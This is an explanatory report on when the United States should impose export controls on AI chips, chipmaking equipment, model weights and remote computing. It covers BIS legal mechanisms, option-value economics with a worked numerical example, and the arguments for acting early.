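# When to Impose AI Export Controls: Acting Early, Holding Back, or Preparing to Act

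## How export controls on AI work

An export control forbids sending an item, or giving access to it, across a border or to a foreign person without a government licence. Such rules have long covered weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by controlling the chips used to train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls.

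A government often has to decide on a control before it knows how dangerous the technology will be. The Biden administration faced this problem in the autumn of 2022, when the American chip designer Nvidia was releasing the H100, a large improvement on its earlier AI chip, and ChatGPT had not yet appeared. The administration could stop sales of such chips to China at once, or let them continue and keep the power to stop them later, when AI might matter more. It stopped them on 7 October. Two months later, Rasser and Wolf (2022) defended the timing in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, while granting that one could ask whether the United States had squandered future leverage, the influence a supplier has over a buyer who depends on it. The same choice has since come up over chip-design software, model weights, rented computing power and access to AI models themselves.

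### What a government can restrict

Chips are the most direct target, because training an advanced model takes an enormous amount of computation. The October 2022 rule barred anyone without a licence from supplying leading-edge graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use, to anyone in China. Without these GPUs, a developer has less computing power to train and run models.

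BIS defines the controlled chips by technical thresholds, and manufacturers design products to stay below them. The Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia did this. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100, the company made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS revised the thresholds in October 2023 to cover those two chips, and Nvidia then announced the H20. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This is the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip, and some experts regard it as a key chokepoint for China's own chip production.

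Controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China, over the longer term, from making the chips it cannot buy. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply about 90 per cent of the machines used to make advanced chips, according to Rasser and Wolf. The 2022 rule restricted certain American machines for making advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. It was meant to freeze Chinese production at around the 16/14-nanometre generation, where transistors change from flat to three-dimensional. A companion provision covered American parts, software and technology going to Chinese firms that build chipmaking machines, so that China could not assemble replacements from American components.

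Chipmaking tools need constant servicing, so the rule also barred "US persons", a category that includes American citizens and companies, from maintaining or upgrading equipment in China's advanced chip factories without a licence. This restriction affected production lines that were already running. It did not apply to Japanese or Dutch engineers working for non-American companies, who could go on servicing the same tools.

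These restrictions still allow a good deal of trade. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives three purposes for the 2022 and 2023 rules: to deny China advanced AI chips, to prevent it from buying or making alternatives, and to protect American firms' revenue by letting them keep selling less advanced products. The third purpose explains why the rules have thresholds and why so much of the argument since has been about where to set them.

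Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. A control on weights therefore denies a rival the finished model, whereas chip controls restrict the hardware needed to make one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, meaning those with unpublished weights, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. BIS never enforced the control and removed it from its list in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records. American AI controls have mostly covered hardware, which Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) attributes to regulators' doubts that most software controls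 would work.

Remote access means using chips or a model over a network without possessing them. A Chinese company can rent time on GPUs in a Malaysian data centre and train a model there without any chip entering China. For years this was lawful. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) described cloud services as a path of least resistance for buyers who could not import the chips. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access indirectly, by controlling the hardware. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant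 computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

### From statute to licence

Nearly all of these controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives the President authority over exports of dual-use items. Separate statutes cover weapons, handled by the State Department, and financial sanctions, handled by the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations. These contain the Commerce Control List, which assigns each controlled item a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips.

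An exporter may need a licence to sell a listed item, depending on why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the item and where it is going. For AI chips, the requirement also depends on who owns the buyer. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for advanced chips meant for companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese parent, unless an exception applied.

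If an export needs a licence, the outcome depends on licensing policy, the standard by which officials judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse applications by default. Some lawyers consider this effectively a ban, although BIS clarified in October 2023 that it could still approve individual cases. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application against set conditions. The licensing policy can matter more than whether a chip is on the control list. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) analyses. The H200 still needed a licence, but the change made approval more likely.

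Goods that are not on the list can also need a licence. BIS can restrict a US-origin item because of what the buyer will do with it (an end-use control) or who the buyer is (an end-user control). The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS believes act against US security or foreign policy interests. Its weakness is that it covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. In November 2020, Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not list Honor, which then resumed partnerships with American suppliers.

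The last step, enforcement, relies heavily on exporters. They must watch for "red flags", such as a customer whose stated use makes little sense, but their liability depends partly on what they knew. BIS also inspects foreign buyers, but has had difficulty doing so in China. Punishment can come years after a sale. BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in 2015. The American firm Cadence sold the university chip-design software between 2015 and 2021. In July 2025, up to ten years after those sales, Cadence pleaded guilty to illegal dealings with the university and paid about $213 million to settle criminal and civil charges.

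### Foreign-made goods and foreign staff

Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's most advanced chips, so an ordinary control on shipments from the United States would miss them. The Bureau of Industry and Security covers them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule, set out in the bureau's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, brings a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is such a product or has a major component that is. The exporter then checks separately whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

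The effect on AI chips is sweeping because all chip factories use at least some American equipment. Rasser and Wolf concluded that every leading-edge GPU in the world had therefore come under US control. In 2020, BIS had tried a narrower version against Huawei, covering chips that any firm made for Huawei with American technology or equipment. The US keeps this jurisdiction only while foreign factories use American tools, which is one reason the timing of a control matters.

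Export controls also cover some transfers inside the United States, known as "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to an employee who is a foreign national, the law treats the release as an export to that employee's country, and the company may need a licence. Most exporters of goods rarely face this problem, but AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so the rule can determine who may work on a project.

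### Which controls can take effect within days

New legislation is the slow way to change export controls. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, had passed the House of Representatives by February 2026 but was still pending at the end of June.

BIS itself can move much faster because Congress has exempted it from the usual rulemaking procedure. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before the rule becomes binding. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title exempts export control functions, with narrow exceptions, from those requirements and from the ordinary provisions for judicial review. The President only has to notify two congressional committees before the regulations change. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the government has considered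 public comments. It filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on the 16th, and the rule took effect on the 19th, with comments open until January.

BIS can also use an interim final rule to create a new foreign direct product rule. It published a fact sheet on two new foreign direct product rules less than 24 hours after Russian troops crossed into Ukraine in February 2022, according to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, a guide by the training company Learn Export Compliance. Such figures leave out the time officials spent drafting the rules. Exporters may also have months to comply after a rule takes effect. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on publication in January 2025 but gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. Two days before that period ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

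The quickest instrument is the is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS does not have to issue a general rule first, and the requirement can take effect as soon as the company receives the letter. In May 2025 BIS used these letters to restrict sales of chip-design software to China, and it withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnet exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one to control two AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this step unprecedented.

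A letter still needs a legal basis. That letter relied on ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. A customer of the developer has sued, arguing, among other things, that the department exceeded its powers. A letter also leaves other companies unsure whether the same reasoning applies to them. Mayer Brown describes a middle course: BIS would publish technical criteria under 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, so that every developer could see which models need a licence.

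### Chronology

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related services for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip thresholds to catch versions designed for the Chinese market.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and closed model weights.
- **13 May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
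- **December 2025:** President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China; BIS relaxes its licensing policy the following month.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department orders the AI developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or releasing them to any foreign person.
- **19 November 2026:** The interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips takes effect.

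### Three positions on timing

People who accept that some controls on AI are justified still disagree about when to impose them. Advocates of acting early want controls in place before the danger is certain, because a restriction hurts a rival most before it has stockpiled the item or learned to make it. Others would hold controls in reserve. They argue that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, and that cutting off supply too soon gives up that leverage and speeds China's effort to replace imports. A third group wants the government to secure the necessary legal powers, staff, information and agreements now, so that it can impose precise controls quickly once the evidence justifies them.

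## How to value waiting when a step cannot be undone

The three positions on timing all depend on what waiting is worth. Economists have studied that question since the 1970s, first for forests and later for factories. They use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The theory warns against taking an irreversible step too soon. With export controls it is hard to say which step is irreversible, because shipping a chip and refusing to ship it can both have lasting effects.

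### Where option value comes from

Suppose a government must decide, in each of two periods, whether to keep a forest or permanently clear it for farming. The value of keeping the forest is unknown at first, but the government will learn it before the second period. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces the unknown value with the average of the possible values, and recommends clearing if farming is worth more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this method favours development too much, because only a government that has kept the forest can use what it learns to choose again. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion using the case of a ring road through the public forests around Paris, and proved that it holds even for a planner who does not mind risk.

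The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, assigns values to the choices about the forest. Keeping it in both periods is worth 320 if its conservation value proves high and 60 if it proves low. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. A government that waits to learn the conservation value will therefore end up with 320 if it is high and 140 if it is low, whereas a government that promised at the outset to keep the forest forever would end up with 320 or 60.

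Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to business. A firm can build a factory now, at a cost it cannot recover, or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Even if the factory would be profitable on average, the firm may do better to wait and build only if the price rises. Building now gives up the option to wait, so the firm should count the value of that option as part of the factory's cost. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had stated the rule that a firm should invest only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

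Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest and the factory are formally the same problem. If A and B are the payoffs from the two choices open later, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news arrives, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, since a decision-maker can always ignore the news. It is zero if no useful news arrives or if the decision-maker can no longer act on the news.

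### Irreversible effects on both sides

The case for controlling early is that BIS cannot recall a chip that has reached a buyer in China, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. But controls can also have effects that are hard to reverse, which favours holding off. Nvidia may never win back a customer that has rewritten its software for a Chinese chip, and a Chinese manufacturer that has built a factory to serve that customer will not close it when Washington relaxes a rule.

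Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, analysed the same conflict in pollution control, where ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses two effects. A policy to cut emissions makes firms spend money they cannot recover, which is a reason to wait for better information. Pollution also does irreparable damage, so acting now brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which may make a policy worth adopting even though the ordinary analysis rejects it.

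How they balance depends on the case. In Pindyck's simplest model, the whole cost of the policy is unrecoverable, and the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. The government should then wait until that harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the ordinary break-even level. γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows, so more uncertainty raises the threshold and justifies a longer wait. Pindyck also describes work by the economist Charles Kolstad, which finds that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if the pollution is permanent and none of the policy's cost is unrecoverable. When some of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty can favor either acting early or waiting.

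According to Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, the economic effect is often larger than the environmental one. This somewhat supports waiting, but it comes from environmental policy, and Sims then re-examines it for damage that sets in at a tipping point. A dangerous AI capability could resemble a tipping point, because publishing it once can spread it everywhere.

A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares the value of waiting for information with the penalty for acting late. Without a penalty, waiting is always better, and its value rises with how much the planner learns about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Once the penalty is large enough, it outweighs the value of the information and the planner should act at once. The choice therefore depends on how fast a government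 learns compared with how fast late action becomes harder.

Acting gets harder the longer a government waits, and this happens faster for some exports than for others. The steps below are listed from hardest to easiest to undo, ending with the export control itself.

| Step | How far a government can undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing model weights | Not at all | Every copy, and every model that people build from one |
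| Shipping AI chips | Hardly at all | Working chips, until newer ones make them uncompetitive |
| Selling chipmaking machines | Partly, by stopping servicing and spare parts | The machines, and what their operators have learned |
| Renting out computing power | Almost entirely, for future use | Any model the customer has already trained |
| Offering a model over a network | Almost entirely, for future use | Answers and know-how that users have saved |
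| Imposing an export control | The rule, within days; its effects, slowly or never | Lost customers, new competitors and buyers' distrust |

The case for controlling early is strongest for model weights, because a late control does nothing about weights that are already public. It is weaker for access over a network, which a supplier can switch off. But a customer who rents enough computing power for a few months may leave with a finished model, so a government that waits is still allowing a series of small irreversible steps.

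The last row is the hardest to judge. BIS easily lifted its 2025 restrictions on chip-design software, but whether such a control does permanent damage depends on what the buyer would have done without it. If China would have built its own industry anyway, the control did not cause that damage, and the argument for waiting is much weaker.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a control causes lost sales and other burdens totaling K = 10. The capability has a probability p = 0.2 of proving dangerous, in which case it does harm D = 100. A control imposed now prevents all of that harm. If the government waits, it learns whether the capability is dangerous and imposes a control only if it is, but the control then prevents only a share e of the harm.

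Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if the capability proves harmless. If it proves dangerous, the government pays for the control and suffers the harm that the control comes too late to prevent. On average, waiting costs

p(K + (1 − e)D).

If a late control averts half the harm, waiting costs 0.2 × (10 + 50) = 12. Acting now costs 10, so the government should act now. If a late control averts 80 per cent of the harm, waiting costs 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6, and the government should wait. The two choices cost the same when a late control averts 60 per cent of the harm (e = 0.6).

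Preparing a control in advance raises e. Raising e from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the cost of waiting from 12 to 6, but this readiness is worth at most 4, because without it the government would have acted now at a cost of 10 rather than waited at a cost of 12. In the theory's terms, the option to wait is worth nothing at e = 0.5 and 4 at e = 0.8.

The example so far assumes that an early control averts all the harm. Suppose instead that smuggling or Chinese substitutes reduce this to 70 per cent. The expected loss from acting now is then 16, made up of 10 from the control itself and 0.2 × 30 = 6 from the harm it fails to avert. Waiting then has the lower expected loss, even if a late control averts only half the harm.

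| Average cost | e = 0.5 | e = 0.6 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| Acting now, if that averts all the harm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acting now, if that averts 70 per cent | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A single condition covers all of these cases. If an early control averts a share a of the harm, the government should act now when

(a − e)pD > (1 − p)K.

The left side is the extra harm that an early control prevents, and the right side is the money that waiting saves if the danger turns out not to exist. With these numbers, an early control has to avert at least 40 percentage points more of the harm than a late one to justify acting early. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about timing if they differ on how much less effective a late control would be.

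The result is also sensitive to p, the probability of a dangerous AI capability, which nobody can estimate to within five percentage points. With e = 0.5 and a perfect early control, lowering p from 0.2 to 0.15 reduces the expected harm of waiting from 12 to 9, enough to reverse the decision.

The simplified example assumes that the government always learns the truth in time to act on it, but in practice the warning may be false or never come. The example also treats the cost of a control as unrecoverable, although a control that is cheap to reverse also preserves the government's options. If the government could recover half of the 10 by lifting the control once the capability proved harmless, acting now would cost 6 on average, the same as waiting with e = 0.8.

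The other large omission is the buyer's response. A Chinese company that expects a control will stockpile chips, which lowers e, and one that suffers a control will look for substitutes, which lowers a. Models of economic coercion start from reactions like these. An average is also a poor guide to a catastrophe, because a government might reasonably accept a loss larger than the expected harm to avoid the risk. The OECD chapter raises a related difficulty about climate change, where nobody knows the probabilities, but adds that waiting can still help if it reveals something about them.

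### When waiting is a real option

Putting off a decision gives a government an option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models how companies adopt AI, takes three from earlier management research: a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes.

The option to impose export controls later depends on legal authority, which ECRA largely supplies, and on conditions that the law does not control. If Chinese chipmakers learn to make comparable chips without American equipment, BIS will still have its legal powers but nothing to apply them to.

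Losses are hardest to limit when model weights are published. They are easier to limit when the export is a modest quantity of chips a generation behind the best, since the seller can stop before the next shipment.

A government that waits may later have the power to impose a control but find it too damaging to use. The software restrictions, for example, ended after China agreed to license rare earth magnets again. A control held in reserve is worth less if the other side has acquired a means of retaliation by the time the control is needed.

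Tewari's model also includes an option between committing and waiting: a company can run a pilot, a small trial that earns nothing at first but teaches its staff how to use the technology. A pilot beats plain waiting only when the ability it builds is worth more than the trial costs. Similarly, preparing an export control in advance beats plain waiting only when the readiness is worth more than it costs. In the worked example, a government that spent 5 on readiness would have done better to impose the control at once.

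### The Collingridge dilemma

Option theory assumes that a government that waits can still act later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that it usually could. In a 1980 book, he argued that a technology is easiest to steer when society understands it least. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes his short version in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and change is slow and expensive.

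Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct once they had found their mistakes. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. He advised keeping several technical options open and not relying on a few very large installations. Applied to export controls, his advice favours rules that officials can tighten or loosen by degrees, such as a performance threshold or a yearly quota, over an outright ban or unrestricted sale.

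The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, separates what regulators know from what they can do, which depends on technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. It points out that regulators have dealt well with many new technologies whose dangers came from familiar causes, such as known pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but competent organisations ran the systems with several built-in layers of protection. They have struggled with newly discovered kinds of harm and with diffuse, loosely defined technologies.

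AI has features of both groups. Its possible harms are new and hard to define, which is a reason to expect trouble. Yet the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and a government can count them. This helps explain why controls started with hardware, where BIS could act before it understood the harms. The article also warns that controls that catch up with a technology late count as a success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

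### Learning by waiting and learning by deployment

Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and it is unclear how much anyone can learn about AI while holding it back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's risks over time, and conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

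The economist Joshua Gans puts more weight on learning through use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, he argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while they can still be limited. On this view, a control that keeps a technology out of use also prevents people from discovering its dangers. The argument applies less directly to exports, because American officials may learn little from a model that a Chinese company trains and runs in private.

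Early lessons can also go out of date. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of how to pace AI development, asks whether to stop for safety research early or later. Stopping early is best if research is equally productive at every stage and its results stay valid for stronger models. The case for stopping early weakens if stronger models speed up the research, or if knowledge loses value as capability grows. In one version of the study's mathematical model, half of what researchers know survives each unit of progress. A government that delays a control to study today's AI models faces the same risk, because what it learns may not apply to later ones.

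Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by deployment. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal something about the dangers, but scaling up risks locking them in and waiting delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ from society's because it may ignore part of the harm or take an outsized share of the gains.

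Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in this setting, no policy has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit, whatever the firm may secretly know. The limit caps how much the firm may scale up in each period, and the regulator resets it as it learns more. The proof relies on the firm being keener to scale up than society is. If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it must have seen a reason for caution that society would share, so the regulator only has to guard against the firm going too fast, which the cap prevents.

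They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that the regulator will never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because firms give less weight to a rule they expect to disappear. But the proof assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, so it does not cover a successor with different aims, such as the administration that dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

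*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), explains why the cap has to be hard by comparing it with a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research. Under such a tax, a long run without accidents can make a firm just optimistic enough to continue when society would rather stop, and the eventual losses have no limit. In their 2026 paper, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The earlier paper is a reason to be careful with that inference, because we would also see no disasters before a rare and very large one.

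For exports, a speed limit might be a yearly quota on chips for Chinese buyers, which BIS would raise or lower as evidence came in. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a single developer, a regulator that can see how far the technology has advanced, and a cap that nobody can break. There are many Chinese developers, BIS can only partly observe their progress, and some buyers would turn to smugglers. Above all, the quota would limit only the computing power that comes from American technology, so its effect would depend on how much China could produce itself.

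## The case for imposing controls early

In late 2022 China could not make the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on foreign machines in its attempts to make them. The case for imposing controls early is that this dependence might not last.

### The October 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule is the main example of an early control. Rasser and Wolf divide it into five parts. Four restrict GPUs, machines for making advanced logic chips, support from US persons for advanced logic and memory factories, and supplies for Chinese toolmakers. The machine controls mainly affected Applied Materials and Lam Research, and covered only machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time. The fifth requires a licence for foreign-made goods that depend on American technology if they are going into a Chinese supercomputer or to any of 28 listed Chinese organisations, which had provided high-performance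 computing for China's military.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought all five parts of its 2022 controls into force within two weeks. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the equipment restrictions took effect immediately, the restrictions on US persons on 12 October, and the chip restrictions on 21 October. BIS reviewed licence applications to supply Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial, and applications to supply foreign-owned factories in China case by case.

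ECRA has a separate procedure for emerging technologies that includes a public comment period. In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose not to use that procedure for the equipment controls, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It justified the controls on grounds of regional stability instead.

For decades the United States had refused to export weapons technology to China, or ordinary goods that it knew would go into weapons. The new rule covered unmodified commercial products. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use, had made it too hard to tell where a product would end up. Rasser and Wolf go further, treating the ability to make advanced chips in China as a security risk, whoever uses them. A government that takes this view has no reason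 to wait for evidence of misuse.

### As large a lead as possible

President Biden's national security adviser had explained the reasoning behind the rule three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", needing to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

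This new aim favours acting early. Under a sliding scale, officials raise the performance limit as the best chips improve, so that China stays a fixed distance behind. A government that wants the largest possible lead keeps the limit where it is, so its lead depends on when it set the limit. Suppose that the best chips double in performance every two years, and that China can neither buy nor make anything above the limit. If officials fix the limit at the level of the best chips in 2022, the best chips will be four times as powerful as China's by 2026. If they wait until 2024 and fix it at that year's level, the best chips will be only twice as powerful by 2026.

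The consultant Paul Triolo objects in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that nobody in the industry considered 16/14-nanometre chips advanced in 2022, when leading factories were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. That would be a flaw in a rule meant only to keep China from the frontier, but a rule meant to maximise the lead needs a threshold well behind the frontier. Triolo's complaint that the administration did no cost-benefit analysis is harder to answer, because the goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify when extending it further stops being worth the lost sales.

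The policy also removed most of the distinction between civilian and military chips, as Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) points out. Sullivan defended this in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, arguing that Chinese technology companies have such close ties to the military that the United States could not enforce a rule allowing chips for civilian use but not for military use.

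In the same interview, Sullivan declined to predict when powerful AI would arrive. He thought it might come within a couple of years and that the government had to plan for this, but he was not certain it would come even by 2030. In the worked example's terms, he was relying more on a large D than on a high p.

Sullivan also told Schneider, in *Jake Sullivan*, that the administration had weighed the risk of Chinese retaliation beforehand and had kept the controls narrow to avoid it. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025. Triolo sees this as a response to the chip controls, whereas Sullivan blames President Trump's 145 per cent tariffs. If Triolo is right, the early controls provoked stronger retaliation than their designers expected.

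### Why Rasser and Wolf would not wait for more leverage

In 2022, the growth of AI training was a good reason to delay an embargo on chips. The computation used in a model's final training run was doubling about every ten months. If that continued, a training run in late 2026 would need about 28 times as much as one in late 2022. A Chinese developer with a modest stock of chips might cope with an embargo in 2022 but not in 2026, so the United States would gain leverage by waiting.

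Rasser and Wolf reply that officials could not rely on this. To choose the best moment, officials would have to forecast China's progress, which is difficult even when scientists from the two countries work together. Joint research was declining, and China was hiding its achievements. Forecasts also became less reliable the further ahead officials looked.

The trend toward using more computation might also end. Training had become so expensive that researchers had a strong incentive to find methods that needed less computation. Rasser and Wolf mention transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, and hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. If one of these succeeded, an embargo held in reserve could become ineffective before anyone imposed it. Chinese developers could also rent computing power abroad, which the 2022 rule allowed.

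Rasser and Wolf accept that controls would make Beijing more eager to replace foreign chips. But China had been trying for years, had fallen well short of the production targets it set in 2015, and lacked skills and components that money alone could not buy. They are more concerned that companies elsewhere would remove American technology from their products to escape the rule. They write that the administration took a calculated risk on this.

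Their point about computation has since proved weaker than their point about secrecy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 GPUs, that the largest American training runs since then have used about 100,000, and that a single model might need millions by 2030. More efficient methods have not ended the demand for chips, so waiting would have brought more leverage in this respect.

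The Chinese chipmaker SMIC reached 7-nanometre production in 2022 using older machines, which few experts had thought possible. CSIS suggests that the United States may learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years after they happen. CSIS infers this from China's incentives and does not measure past delays. If CSIS is right, a government that waits for a warning will start to respond a year or two late, when controls can prevent less of the harm.

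### Chips already in China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China, but it could not affect the roughly 790,000 that CSIS estimates Chinese companies had already bought.

CSIS projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Nearly 60 per cent would be American chips that Nvidia had modified for the Chinese market, including 1.9 million of the later H20 and B20 models. The true share may be lower, because the Trump administration began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

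The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation when it released its R1 model in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that month, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei concludes that the H800s among them probably reached China before the 2023 ban. If so, DeepSeek was still using chips that it could no longer have bought.

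But old chips matter less as training runs grow. Chips bought in 2022 will provide only a tiny part of the computing power a leading developer needs in 2028. The stock that matters is the one China holds when dangerous systems become possible. Existing stocks are therefore a stronger reason to impose a control a year or two before that date than ten years before it, although nobody knows the date.

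Buyers can stockpile machines as well as chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* describes how Chinese firms can order chipmaking machines in bulk if Washington acts before its allies do.

The institute sees buying time as the main purpose of the controls. Even if China eventually builds its own chip industry, a delay gives the United States time to expand domestic production and strengthen Taiwan's defences. By this standard, an early control can succeed even if it does not last. The institute also warns that relying too heavily on controls could reduce American leverage in the long run.

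### A lead that compounds

A few years' delay would matter much more if AI began to speed up AI research. Amodei made this argument after DeepSeek nearly matched the performance of American models at a lower cost, leading some people to doubt the value of chip controls.

Amodei starts from the observation that models trained with more computation perform better on a wide range of tasks. Better methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance, by his guess about fourfold a year. Developers respond by training better models, and total spending keeps rising. DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million. Amodei judges that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a cost roughly in line with the existing trend.

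Both countries can adopt such improvements. If a new method makes every chip twice as productive, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective computing power.

Amodei expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The United States and China would both have such systems if China could obtain the chips; otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. They could then use these systems to build better ones, which might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei did not think smuggling would change this, because traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

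Rasser and Wolf wanted to act early partly because better methods might make chips less important, but Amodei argues that chips will stay important whatever methods are used. If he is right, American leverage was likely to grow for as long as China could not make enough chips itself, so his case for acting early depends on powerful AI arriving soon.

Anthropic made a longer version of the argument in *2028*, published in May 2026. The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead, and that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects transformative AI to have arrived. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods, and AI models will do a growing share of this work.

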